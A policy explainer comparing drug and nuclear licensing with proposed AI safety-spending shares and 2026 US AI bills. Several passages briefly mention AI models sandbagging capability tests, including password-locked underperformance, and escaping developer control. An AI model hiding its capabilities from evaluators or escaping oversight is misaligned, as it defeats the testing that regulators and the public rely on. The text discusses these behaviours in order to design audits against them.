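# Limits of the Drug and Nuclear Analogies for Compulsory AI Safety Effort

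## What do drug and nuclear regulators control, and why are they compared with AI rules?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and, later, run a nuclear power plant there. Both agencies require the company to present evidence before the public is exposed to the hazard, and both can refuse permission.

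People who argue about rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often cite drug and nuclear regulators. Some want a similar agency for AI, while others cite slow drug approvals and costly reactors as a warning. Other proposals would regulate the developer's effort rather than the product, by requiring companies that build AI models to spend a fixed share of their money, staff time or computing power on safety. Such a rule would not require anyone to get permission, so it is unclear how far the history of drugs and reactors applies to it. That depends on what the two regulators do at each step.

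### How a drug reaches the market

Congress gave the FDA its powers gradually, mostly after scandals. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a US research group on AI policy, recounts the main episodes. A 1906 law dealt with labels. In 1938, after a poisonous elixir of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to apply to the FDA with proof that a drug was safe before marketing it. The 1962 amendment came after thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that the FDA had refused to approve, caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. Since then, companies have also had to show that their drugs work.

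A developer first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the developer must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide for developers, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the plan for each proposed study and any earlier results in humans. The agency has 30 days to review it. It can impose a "clinical hold", for instance if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications, but holds are rare and reviewers more often send comments. Trials then proceed in three phases.

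| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and look for an effect | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and catch rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

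Multiplying the FDA's percentages together shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 make it through Phase 3. Officials do not have to refuse each of the others, because a developer can end its trials at any time and has good reason to do so when results are poor.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two large controlled trials. When the trials are done, the company files a New Drug Application containing all the animal and human data, the analyses, and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to finish most standard reviews in about ten months. Its reviewers weigh benefit against risk, so the agency can approve a drug with serious side effects if the disease is severe enough.

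After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies, often called Phase 4, with several thousand patients. It also inspects factories, collects reports of harm, asks for label changes and can take a drug off the market. But the AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power and the company's motive to comply are both greatest just before the drug goes on sale, because the company cannot earn anything from it until the agency approves it.

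Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell call this arrangement *approval regulation* in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a regime in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to allow or forbid the next step. The definition excludes rules that make companies test and report but give the regulator no power to stop them, such as a 2023 American executive order on AI. It also excludes barriers to entry that involve no testing. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments before the decision, and little from the decision itself.

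### How a reactor gets its licence

The NRC's procedure reflects the fact that a reactor is a single large object on a particular piece of land. The two established licensing routes are named after parts of the federal code. Part 50 is the older, and 98% of operating US plants used it, according to *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the think tank Third Way.

Part 50 requires a company to get a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and an operating licence to run it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (July 2020), the company first submits a Safety Analysis Report on the design, the site, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check the report against the regulations. They look at earthquake risks and water conditions at the site, the number of people living nearby, the plant's response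 to accidents, its discharges, its emergency plans and the company's technical competence. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, does its own review, and the staff also prepare an environmental impact statement. The NRC can issue the construction permit after a mandatory public hearing. To get the operating licence, the company files a final report on the finished design and the operating procedures, and the staff and the committee review the safety case again.

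The weakness of this order is that a company can pay to build a plant before it knows whether it may operate it. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which lets it grant a combined licence for construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the results it must achieve, and the NRC allows operation only after verifying that the company has achieved them. The NRC can also certify a standard design for 15 years and approve a site for 10 to 20 years, so that nobody has to settle those questions again for each plant.

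In 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an additional licensing route. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, it replaces rules written around one reactor technology with standards that suit any. Applicants still need permits and licences under Part 53, so the NRC keeps its power to refuse them.

The NRC supervises a nuclear plant for as long as the plant exists. It stations its own staff there as resident inspectors, who monitor daily operations.

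Radiation rules are different again. They limit the yearly dose to 100 millirem for a member of the public (roughly ten chest X-rays) and 5,000 millirem for an adult who works with radiation. For some 50 years, operators have also had to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", or *ALARA*. As Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, a plant that already meets the limit must still keep trying to reduce doses wherever that is reasonable.

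In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," while keeping the dose limits. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports a complaint by the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, that designers of new reactors cannot tell how much shielding will count as reasonable. The agency concluded that ALARA can add cost without a measurable gain in safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disagrees. He told McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that ALARA permits trade-offs and that critics misread it as a demand for the lowest possible dose at any price. Nieh expects little to change at existing large plants, which suggests that any burden from ALARA falls mainly on unfinished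 designs.

### Gates and shares

Lawyers and economists distinguish *outcome rules*, which fix how safe a product or activity must be whatever that costs, from *input rules*, which fix what a firm must spend or do whatever the result. The public dose limit is an outcome rule. ALARA does not fit either category well, because it aims at an outcome but how far a firm must go depends on cost. Drug approval is not simply an input rule either, because the FDA requires companies to run trials but will not let them sell a drug if the results are bad, even if they ran every trial correctly.

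A *safety share* is an input rule in its plain form, requiring a developer to devote at least a set fraction of its budget, staff time or compute to safety work. (*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models.) Suppose a law set the share at 10% and a company had 100,000 specialised chips. The company would have to use the equivalent of 10,000 chips for safety work all year. As long as it did so, it could release any model, even a dangerous one, unless another law prevented it. A company with the same number of chips and a perfectly safe model would have to meet the same requirement. Someone would have to check the accounts and distinguish safety work from *capabilities research*, which aims to make models more able, but developers would not have to wait for officials to approve each model.

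Drug approval and a compulsory AI safety share both involve spending, so they are easy to confuse. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, called for AI companies to prove their products safe to a regulator before launch. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that he told a podcast host that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work, and that AI should face at least that much. But no law requires a drug company to spend a billion dollars. The company spends what it takes to get an answer the FDA will accept, and would gladly spend less. A safety share instead sets the amount a company must spend and leaves open what the money must achieve.

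*Release* means making a finished AI model available to people outside the company that built it. *Internal use* is the company's own use of a model, released or not, including to build the next one. Internal use has no close counterpart in medicine. A drug company gains little from a molecule it is not allowed to sell, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write its software and run its experiments. The *frontier*, meaning the most capable AI models in existence, therefore includes models the public has never seen.

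### Who compared AI with drugs and reactors

The comparison is older than the current generation of AI. The AI Now Institute dates proposals for an agency of this kind to 2017, including Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms*, which likened complex drugs to "black-box" programs, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The comparison reached a wide public in 2023, at a US Senate hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the industry, recommended "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Altman has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory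 Commission for AI.

Some engineers also support the nuclear comparison. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose earlier work included software for nuclear plants, has argued for applying the hazard analysis used in safety-critical engineering to AI. She sat on the advisory council for the AI Now Institute's study, which calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the country needs a new agency. The study examines which of the FDA's separate powers might suit which stage of AI development.

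In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a process to release new models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from nuclear practice a scale of hazard categories, with safeguards attached to each, and the use of examiners who work inside the companies, as they do at power plants and large banks.

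The nuclear comparison here is with civilian plants and the agency that licenses them. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have their own literature. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) examines whether states could restrain AI as they have restrained the bomb, and finds that the differences outweigh the similarities. For example, a state can watch for shipments of reactors and centrifuges, but can do little to stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has openly released it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew on the weapons comparison when he proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Treaties and inspections between rival governments provide almost no evidence about how a domestic regulator affects a company's costs and timetable.

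### A design to copy, or a warning

Marcus, Altman and Hinton cite the agencies as a design to copy. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two policy analysts who oppose licensing, cite them as evidence that safety mandates slow innovation. In 2023 they called an "FDA for algorithms" and related proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Both uses appeared in a single episode in 2026. Weeks after Hassett's remark, the White House postponed signing its order over worries that it would hamper American companies in their race with China. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the version President Trump signed in June cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the review is voluntary in both the earlier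 draft and the signed order, and that both rule out being read as authorising compulsory licensing.

The two uses call for different evidence. Anyone who wants to copy the FDA has to show that its tools would work on AI, which depends partly on whether a regulator can define the product and measure its risks. Drug approval times do not show whether those tools would work. Someone can think the FDA is too slow and still consider its trials a sound way to test safety. Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation is efficient, even for medicines.

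Anyone who cites the agencies as a warning must show that their rules caused the harm. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without a rule, because wages, interest rates and the difficulty of the science may also have changed in the years when reactors became more expensive or drugs scarcer. It also requires knowing which part of the rule did the damage. If drugs were late because finished applications were waiting for a decision, a safety share would not cause the same delay, since it involves no such wait. The warning carries over better if the required work used up money and skilled people, and Carpenter and Ezell's point about where the costs lie gives it some support.

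The same test applies to supporters of safety shares. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because an official had the power to refuse it, so supporters cannot cite that success in favor of a rule that gives nobody that power.

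## Which compulsory AI safety measures have been proposed, and which are gates and which are shares?

Scientists and a small forecasting group have proposed safety shares, and one company has promised one. Legislators have mostly drafted *gates*, rules that let a regulator stop a model at some step. Under approval regulation, the strict kind of gate, the developer must wait for permission, while a looser gate lets the developer go ahead unless an official intervenes.

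### One-third of the research budget

The best-known call for a share is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, published with Hinton and some twenty other researchers in October 2023. They urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. The revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the figure.

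The one-third share applies to R&D, so it excludes what a company spends on serving customers. "Ethical use" is broader than safety in the narrow sense, and a company could plausibly count work on privacy or discrimination as ethical use. The researchers addressed their call to companies and funders and did not draft a statute with penalties. In the same article they asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared, so they evidently considered a share compatible with a gate.

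### OpenAI's 20%

Three months earlier, OpenAI had also promised that over the following four years it would give 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its allocation never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds.

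OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute."

One of the sources said the company had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the commitment falling in the fourth year. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team would get 80 units over the four years at 20% a year, but 20 units at 5% a year. With a commitment this unclear, a company could provide the smaller amount and meet one reading of its promise while its staff believed it had broken that promise.

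The words "to date" tied the promise to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so the team's share of the whole would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got nothing close to 20% even of that fixed amount. The episode is weak evidence about whether a legal requirement would work, because OpenAI faced no auditor and no penalty. But it shows that anyone drafting such a requirement would have to specify what total the share is taken from, over what period, and whether a company may leave most of the work to the end.

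### A share of all compute

The fullest design for a compulsory share is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in the summer of 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project set out what the government could do at home in the meantime, and called its ideas tentative.

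Its plan includes two minimums, with example figures. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. It could also meet the 25% minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. Only the 25% minimum is a safety share. The 70% minimum requires a company to sell the use of its existing models, which earns revenue and leaves at most 30% of its compute for everything else. A 100% minimum would amount to a pause in training, and the group suggests it as a stopgap until the government can administer more precise rules.

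The publication rule is meant to deter companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, since regulators would struggle to tell the two apart. A company that used the published portion for capabilities research would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But a company that must publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would then reveal less about its real models. AI Futures Project therefore proposes starting with a low minimum, such as 5%, so that little would go wrong even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for material such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions. If this produced safety work without much progress in capabilities, the government would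 raise the minimum towards 25%. The group wants pilots at roughly 5% to 20% before any of this becomes urgent.

The auditors would have access much like that of a privileged employee, so they could check where the compute went. The 70% floor needs further rules because a developer could sell compute to a friendly firm, which could use it to generate training data and send the data back. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

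Two other measures in the document are easy to confuse with shares. One would let a company use an AI model in its research only if the model had finished training some months before, perhaps nine. This is an input rule triggered by internal use, but it sets no fraction and involves no test. The group proposes that the government choose between this rule and the compute minimums.

The other is a ceiling on risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. This is an outcome rule, and a very permissive one. With three companies at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. AI Futures Project arrived at the 1% figure by asking what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. In its worked example, the risk without any such regime is 75%. The project acknowledges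 that aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

The group nevertheless regards a risk ceiling as the best of its options if officials could run it competently, because, unlike a compute minimum, it would reward a company for choosing a safer method. But a ceiling depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. A hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked, and companies would press them to find their models safe. A compute minimum binds all frontier companies equally, and an auditor can more easily prove a breach. These advantages support shares better than the example of the drug or nuclear agencies does, since both agencies depend heavily on expert judgment.

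### The choice of denominator

The scientists' one-third and the forecasters' 25% are shares of different totals, so the 25% can easily amount to more than the one-third.

A hypothetical company has a million chips, each of which costs $20,000 a year to own and run, so its yearly compute bill is $20 billion. It uses 600,000 chips to serve customers and 400,000 for research. The research chips cost $8 billion a year, and salaries, data and other research expenses add $4 billion, so its R&D budget is $12 billion. The company had only 250,000 chips some years ago, when it made a promise worded like OpenAI's.

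| Rule | Denominator | Safety effort the company owes each year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the R&D budget | $12 billion | $4 billion, in any mix of staff, chips and grants |
| 25% of all compute | 1,000,000 chips | 250,000 chips, costing $5 billion |
| 5% to 20% of all compute, as in the proposed pilots | 1,000,000 chips | 50,000 to 200,000 chips, costing $1–4 billion |
| 20% of the compute held at the time of the promise | 250,000 chips | 50,000 chips, or 12,500 if the 20% is spread over four years |

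The 25% rule costs this company a billion dollars more than the one-third rule. It also takes five-eighths of the research chips, and the company cannot meet it by hiring people. Under the one-third rule, managers could spend heavily on salaries and leave most of the chips on their existing work. The one-third rule would cost more only if one-third of R&D exceeded a quarter of compute. That requires an R&D budget of more than three-quarters of the compute bill, as a young laboratory with few customers might have.

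Sales also change the result. If the company doubled the number of chips serving customers to 1.2 million and left its research unchanged, it would own 1.6 million chips, and 25% of those would be 400,000, which is as many as it uses for all its research. The one-third rule would still require $4 billion. A required share of all compute therefore grows with a company's commercial success, even if its research doesn't grow. Some people would welcome that, arguing that a widely used model can do more damage, but it is a different policy from matching safety work to the pace of research.

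With the 70% floor added, the company would have to use 700,000 chips to serve customers and 250,000 for safety research, leaving 50,000 for capabilities. If nearly all its research chips had been used for capabilities, that would be a cut of about seven-eighths. The 25% minimum alone would leave 150,000. Much of the plan's effect on capabilities research therefore comes from the requirement to serve customers, which is not a safety requirement. How much such a cut would slow progress is a separate question, partly because some safety research also improves models.

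A bill in Congress already defines a total that could serve as the denominator for a required safety share. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures" as money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The bill uses this total only to decide which companies are big enough to carry extra duties. The total counts affiliates, which makes it harder to hide spending in a subsidiary, and it includes costs whether accountants treat them as expenses or investments. The definition does not list serving customers, so a fraction of this total would resemble the one-third call. Someone would still have to divide the cost of chips used both to train models and to serve customers.

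### Permission before release

Of the measures before Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026) most closely resembles FDA drug approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, much as the FDA relies on trials it does not run itself. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. The approval requirement applies at release, so a company would not need approval for a model it kept for its own use.

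The same authors remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is surprising, because the president's Executive Order 14409 made the review voluntary in June. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) wrote at the end of July that it was still unclear how a review would proceed, which models counted as frontier, and whether developers were really free to decline.

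A few days later, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration for answers. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the government's handling of recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". The senators are political opponents of the president, but their complaint matches the questions Hess had raised. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Hashim and colleagues report. Current practice is therefore a gate at release whose legal force is uncertain. A drug company, by contrast, knows that it may not sell without approval and roughly how long the FDA expects to take.

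### Powers to stop a model

The SAFE AI Act would intervene more in a company's operations. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

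According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This placement resembles the NRC's use of resident inspectors. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which are outcome rules. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which makes the bill a gate. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability is a penalty after the event and needs no gate. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

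The draft also contains the closest thing to a safety share in any of the bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would include compute. But a limit on development doesn't require a minimum amount of safety work, as a safety share does. If CAISI capped capabilities research at 150,000 chips, the imaginary company with 400,000 research chips could move the other 250,000 to serving customers and do no more safety work than before. The 25% minimum would also leave 150,000 chips for capabilities, but the company would have to use the other 250,000 for safety.

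The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, led the original in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without him. The duties in the July version begin with training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or merely starting to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. More duties follow as the company gets bigger:

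| Company | Main duties in the July version |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when releasing it; report critical safety incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending within 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending within 36 months | Retain a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment |

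The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the test that FDA reviewers apply to a drug. Unlike the FDA's, however, an unfavourable judgment would not by itself keep the product off the market. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours, only if it found an *imminent* catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict development, internal use or release. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

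The government would have to justify its order at a hearing. Under drug law, the company bears the burden of proof and cannot sell a drug until it has met that burden. A regulator under the July FRONTIER Act would have no such leverage over a model already on sale. The revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models and still relies on outside verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

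Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own framework in June 2026. Quartz reported that the company asked Congress to require independent evaluation and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. The duties would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold, whose developers earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would test their models, publish summaries of the results, have an outside evaluator review them and protect the models against theft. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines.

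The framework lists AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, along with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. But that kind of development happens inside the company, and the government's power to block applies to deployment. A developer could use an unreleased model to speed up its research without reaching the stage where the government can block the model.

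In October a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers leaked to Politico. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's "release or use", which covers more than deployment. It could do so only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and AI-accelerated development is not on the list.

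*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A power to block can thus leave a regulator weaker than before if the conditions for using it are narrow enough.

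### No share in the bills

No US bill or law appears to set a safety share. None of the nine sections of the July FRONTIER Act contains one, according to Trahan's summary. Hashim and colleagues mention no required fraction of money, staff or compute in their account of MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill's drafters described the state laws closest to theirs, in California, New York and Illinois, as laws about transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but doesn't specify how much they must spend.

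One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that prompted the 70% and 25% proposal. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves. A future regulator could use this monitoring to judge whether a share was having any effect, but the monitoring would not itself allocate compute.

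The experience of drug and nuclear agencies therefore bears most directly on the measures that Congress is considering, while supporters of a safety share have no statute to defend. Several measures combine features, so the table classifies each by the part that would bind a developer.

| Measure | Kind | What triggers it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of AI R&D budgets | Share | Nothing; it applies continuously | Scientists' recommendation |
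| OpenAI's 20% of compute | Share | Nothing; it was to run for four years | Voluntary pledge, unmet according to Kahn's sources |
| 25% of compute for published safety research, with pilots at 5–20% | Share | Nothing; it applies continuously | AI Futures Project proposal |
| 70% of compute for outside customers, or 100% in a pause | Share, but not of safety work | Nothing; it applies continuously | AI Futures Project proposal |
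| Only models at least nine months old in AI research | None of the three; an input rule without a fraction | Internal use | AI Futures Project proposal |
| Ceiling on monthly existential risk | Outcome rule | The company's continuing operations | AI Futures Project proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Gate, with approval required | Release | Senate bill |
| White House review | Gate in practice, voluntary on paper | Release | In use |
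| SAFE AI Act | Gate, with outcome rules as its standards | Internal use for testing; release for the power to block | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Gate, closed only by emergency order | Training for the basic duties; imminent risk in development, internal use or release for an order | Since revised |
| Anthropic's June framework | Gate, with power to block | Size of the training run for the duties; release for a block | Company proposal |
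| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | Gate, with narrow power to block | Imminent risk at release or in use | Under revision |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None of the three; monitoring | Signs of AI self-improvement | House bill |

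## Do the conditions that make drug approval work hold for AI, and for a share of effort?

An official who approves or refuses a product has to know what it is, who is answerable for it and what the evidence means. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this possible for medicines: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure known risks, testing and development that outsiders can see, and an industry whose structure supports the other conditions. Their 2024 paper is about approval requirements for AI models and does not consider a safety share. The list is still useful for assessing one, because a rule that depends on fewer of these conditions should be easier to put into practice.

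### The product and the firm

In drug approval the product is a molecule. The law puts new molecules in a separate category, and doses are similar enough for officials to pool the experience of thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable unit in AI. There is no agreed measure of a model's risk, so legal definitions may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Other companies can also retrain a model, or build software around it that gives it new abilities, which makes it unclear whether the original test results still apply. Any regulator that approves models has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as new.

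Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, defends requiring approval in advance despite these difficulties. His scheme follows how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies would need permission to train such a model and separate permission to deploy it. Aircraft designs also vary, and the FAA handles this by adding special conditions for unusual features, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

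A safety share does not need a defined product. The company owes the same fraction whether it is working on one model or twenty.

Both kinds of rule require an identifiable firm. Every drug application has a sponsor, the company that submits it and is responsible for it, even if someone else discovered the molecule. Patents also help identify the firm, because a company has to claim a molecule to profit from it. The developers of the largest AI models are also well known, but a different company may offer a model to the public. That company may add or remove safeguards while knowing much less about the model than the developer does, so a gate may have to cover both. A share applies only to the developer, but it requires more knowledge of the developer's accounts, including who counts as the user of rented chips and which subsidiaries belong to the total.

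### Tests that measure known risks

Drug reviewers know roughly what can go wrong. Many medicines can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning how to detect the damage, how often it occurs and what its consequences are. Trials and later monitoring usually involve enough patients for statisticians to estimate how likely a harm is.

Carpenter and Ezell think that uncertainty about harms is perhaps where AI differs most from medicine. People can name some harms from AI but cannot say how probable they are, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. There may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Developers already use *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but they tend to look for failures they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial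 institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Unlike a drug, a model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards. AI Futures Project expects that some companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested task and reviewing how the company trained it.

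Opponents of licensing object to the idea of such a test. The critics who attacked an "FDA for algorithms" in 2023 answered Hassett's "proven safe" remark with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. They point out that companies design and test a pill for a specific use, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless. They ask what "safe" would mean for such a model and who would define it. The AI Now Institute, which is far friendlier to regulation, notes that a drug trial measures success against an agreed end point, but makers of general-purpose models seldom claim anything specific enough to test. A regulator would therefore lack good evidence of both a model's benefits and its risks, which the FDA weighs against each other when it judges a drug.

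The objection is strong against requiring proof that a model is safe in every use, but weaker against making approval depend on tests for a few specified dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

Salvador accepts that AI cannot yet meet the numerical standards used elsewhere. The FAA allows a commercial space launch only if expected casualties are no more than 0.0001, and nobody can calculate such a figure for a model. But he doubts that a regulator needs one. It could rule out clearly unacceptable risks and make companies reduce the rest as far as practicable, which resembles ALARA in radiation protection. It could also turn each imagined failure into a concrete requirement, as the FAA does. For instance, pilots might collapse during a flight, so the cabin crew must have an emergency way into the cockpit.

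A list of this kind would give companies something definite to demonstrate, but Salvador concedes that nobody knows how to write a complete list for AI, or how to show reliably that a model meets each item. He puts both problems in his most serious category. His reply to Carpenter and Ezell therefore removes the need for exact probabilities but does not solve the problem of unimagined harms.

The main practical advantage of a share is that it can operate without any of these tests. An auditor can count chips even if nobody can measure the danger. But without the tests, the government cannot tell whether its chosen fraction is too high or too low. AI Futures Project would adjust the fraction by measuring how capable the companies' models are, including unreleased ones. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but the government could not tell from capability scores whether the safety research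 is succeeding.

### Who can see the work

Drug trials are hard to run in secret because the FDA sees the plans in advance and hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians take part. An AI company runs its tests on its own computers and has reasons to keep the details private. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where regulators see hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

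Salvador takes the possibility of fraud seriously. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million diesel cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could try something similar, since researchers have shown that they can train a model to seem less capable until it receives a password. Salvador would have the regulator repeat a secret sample of the company's experiments and build up its own private tests. He is unsure whether that would be enough.

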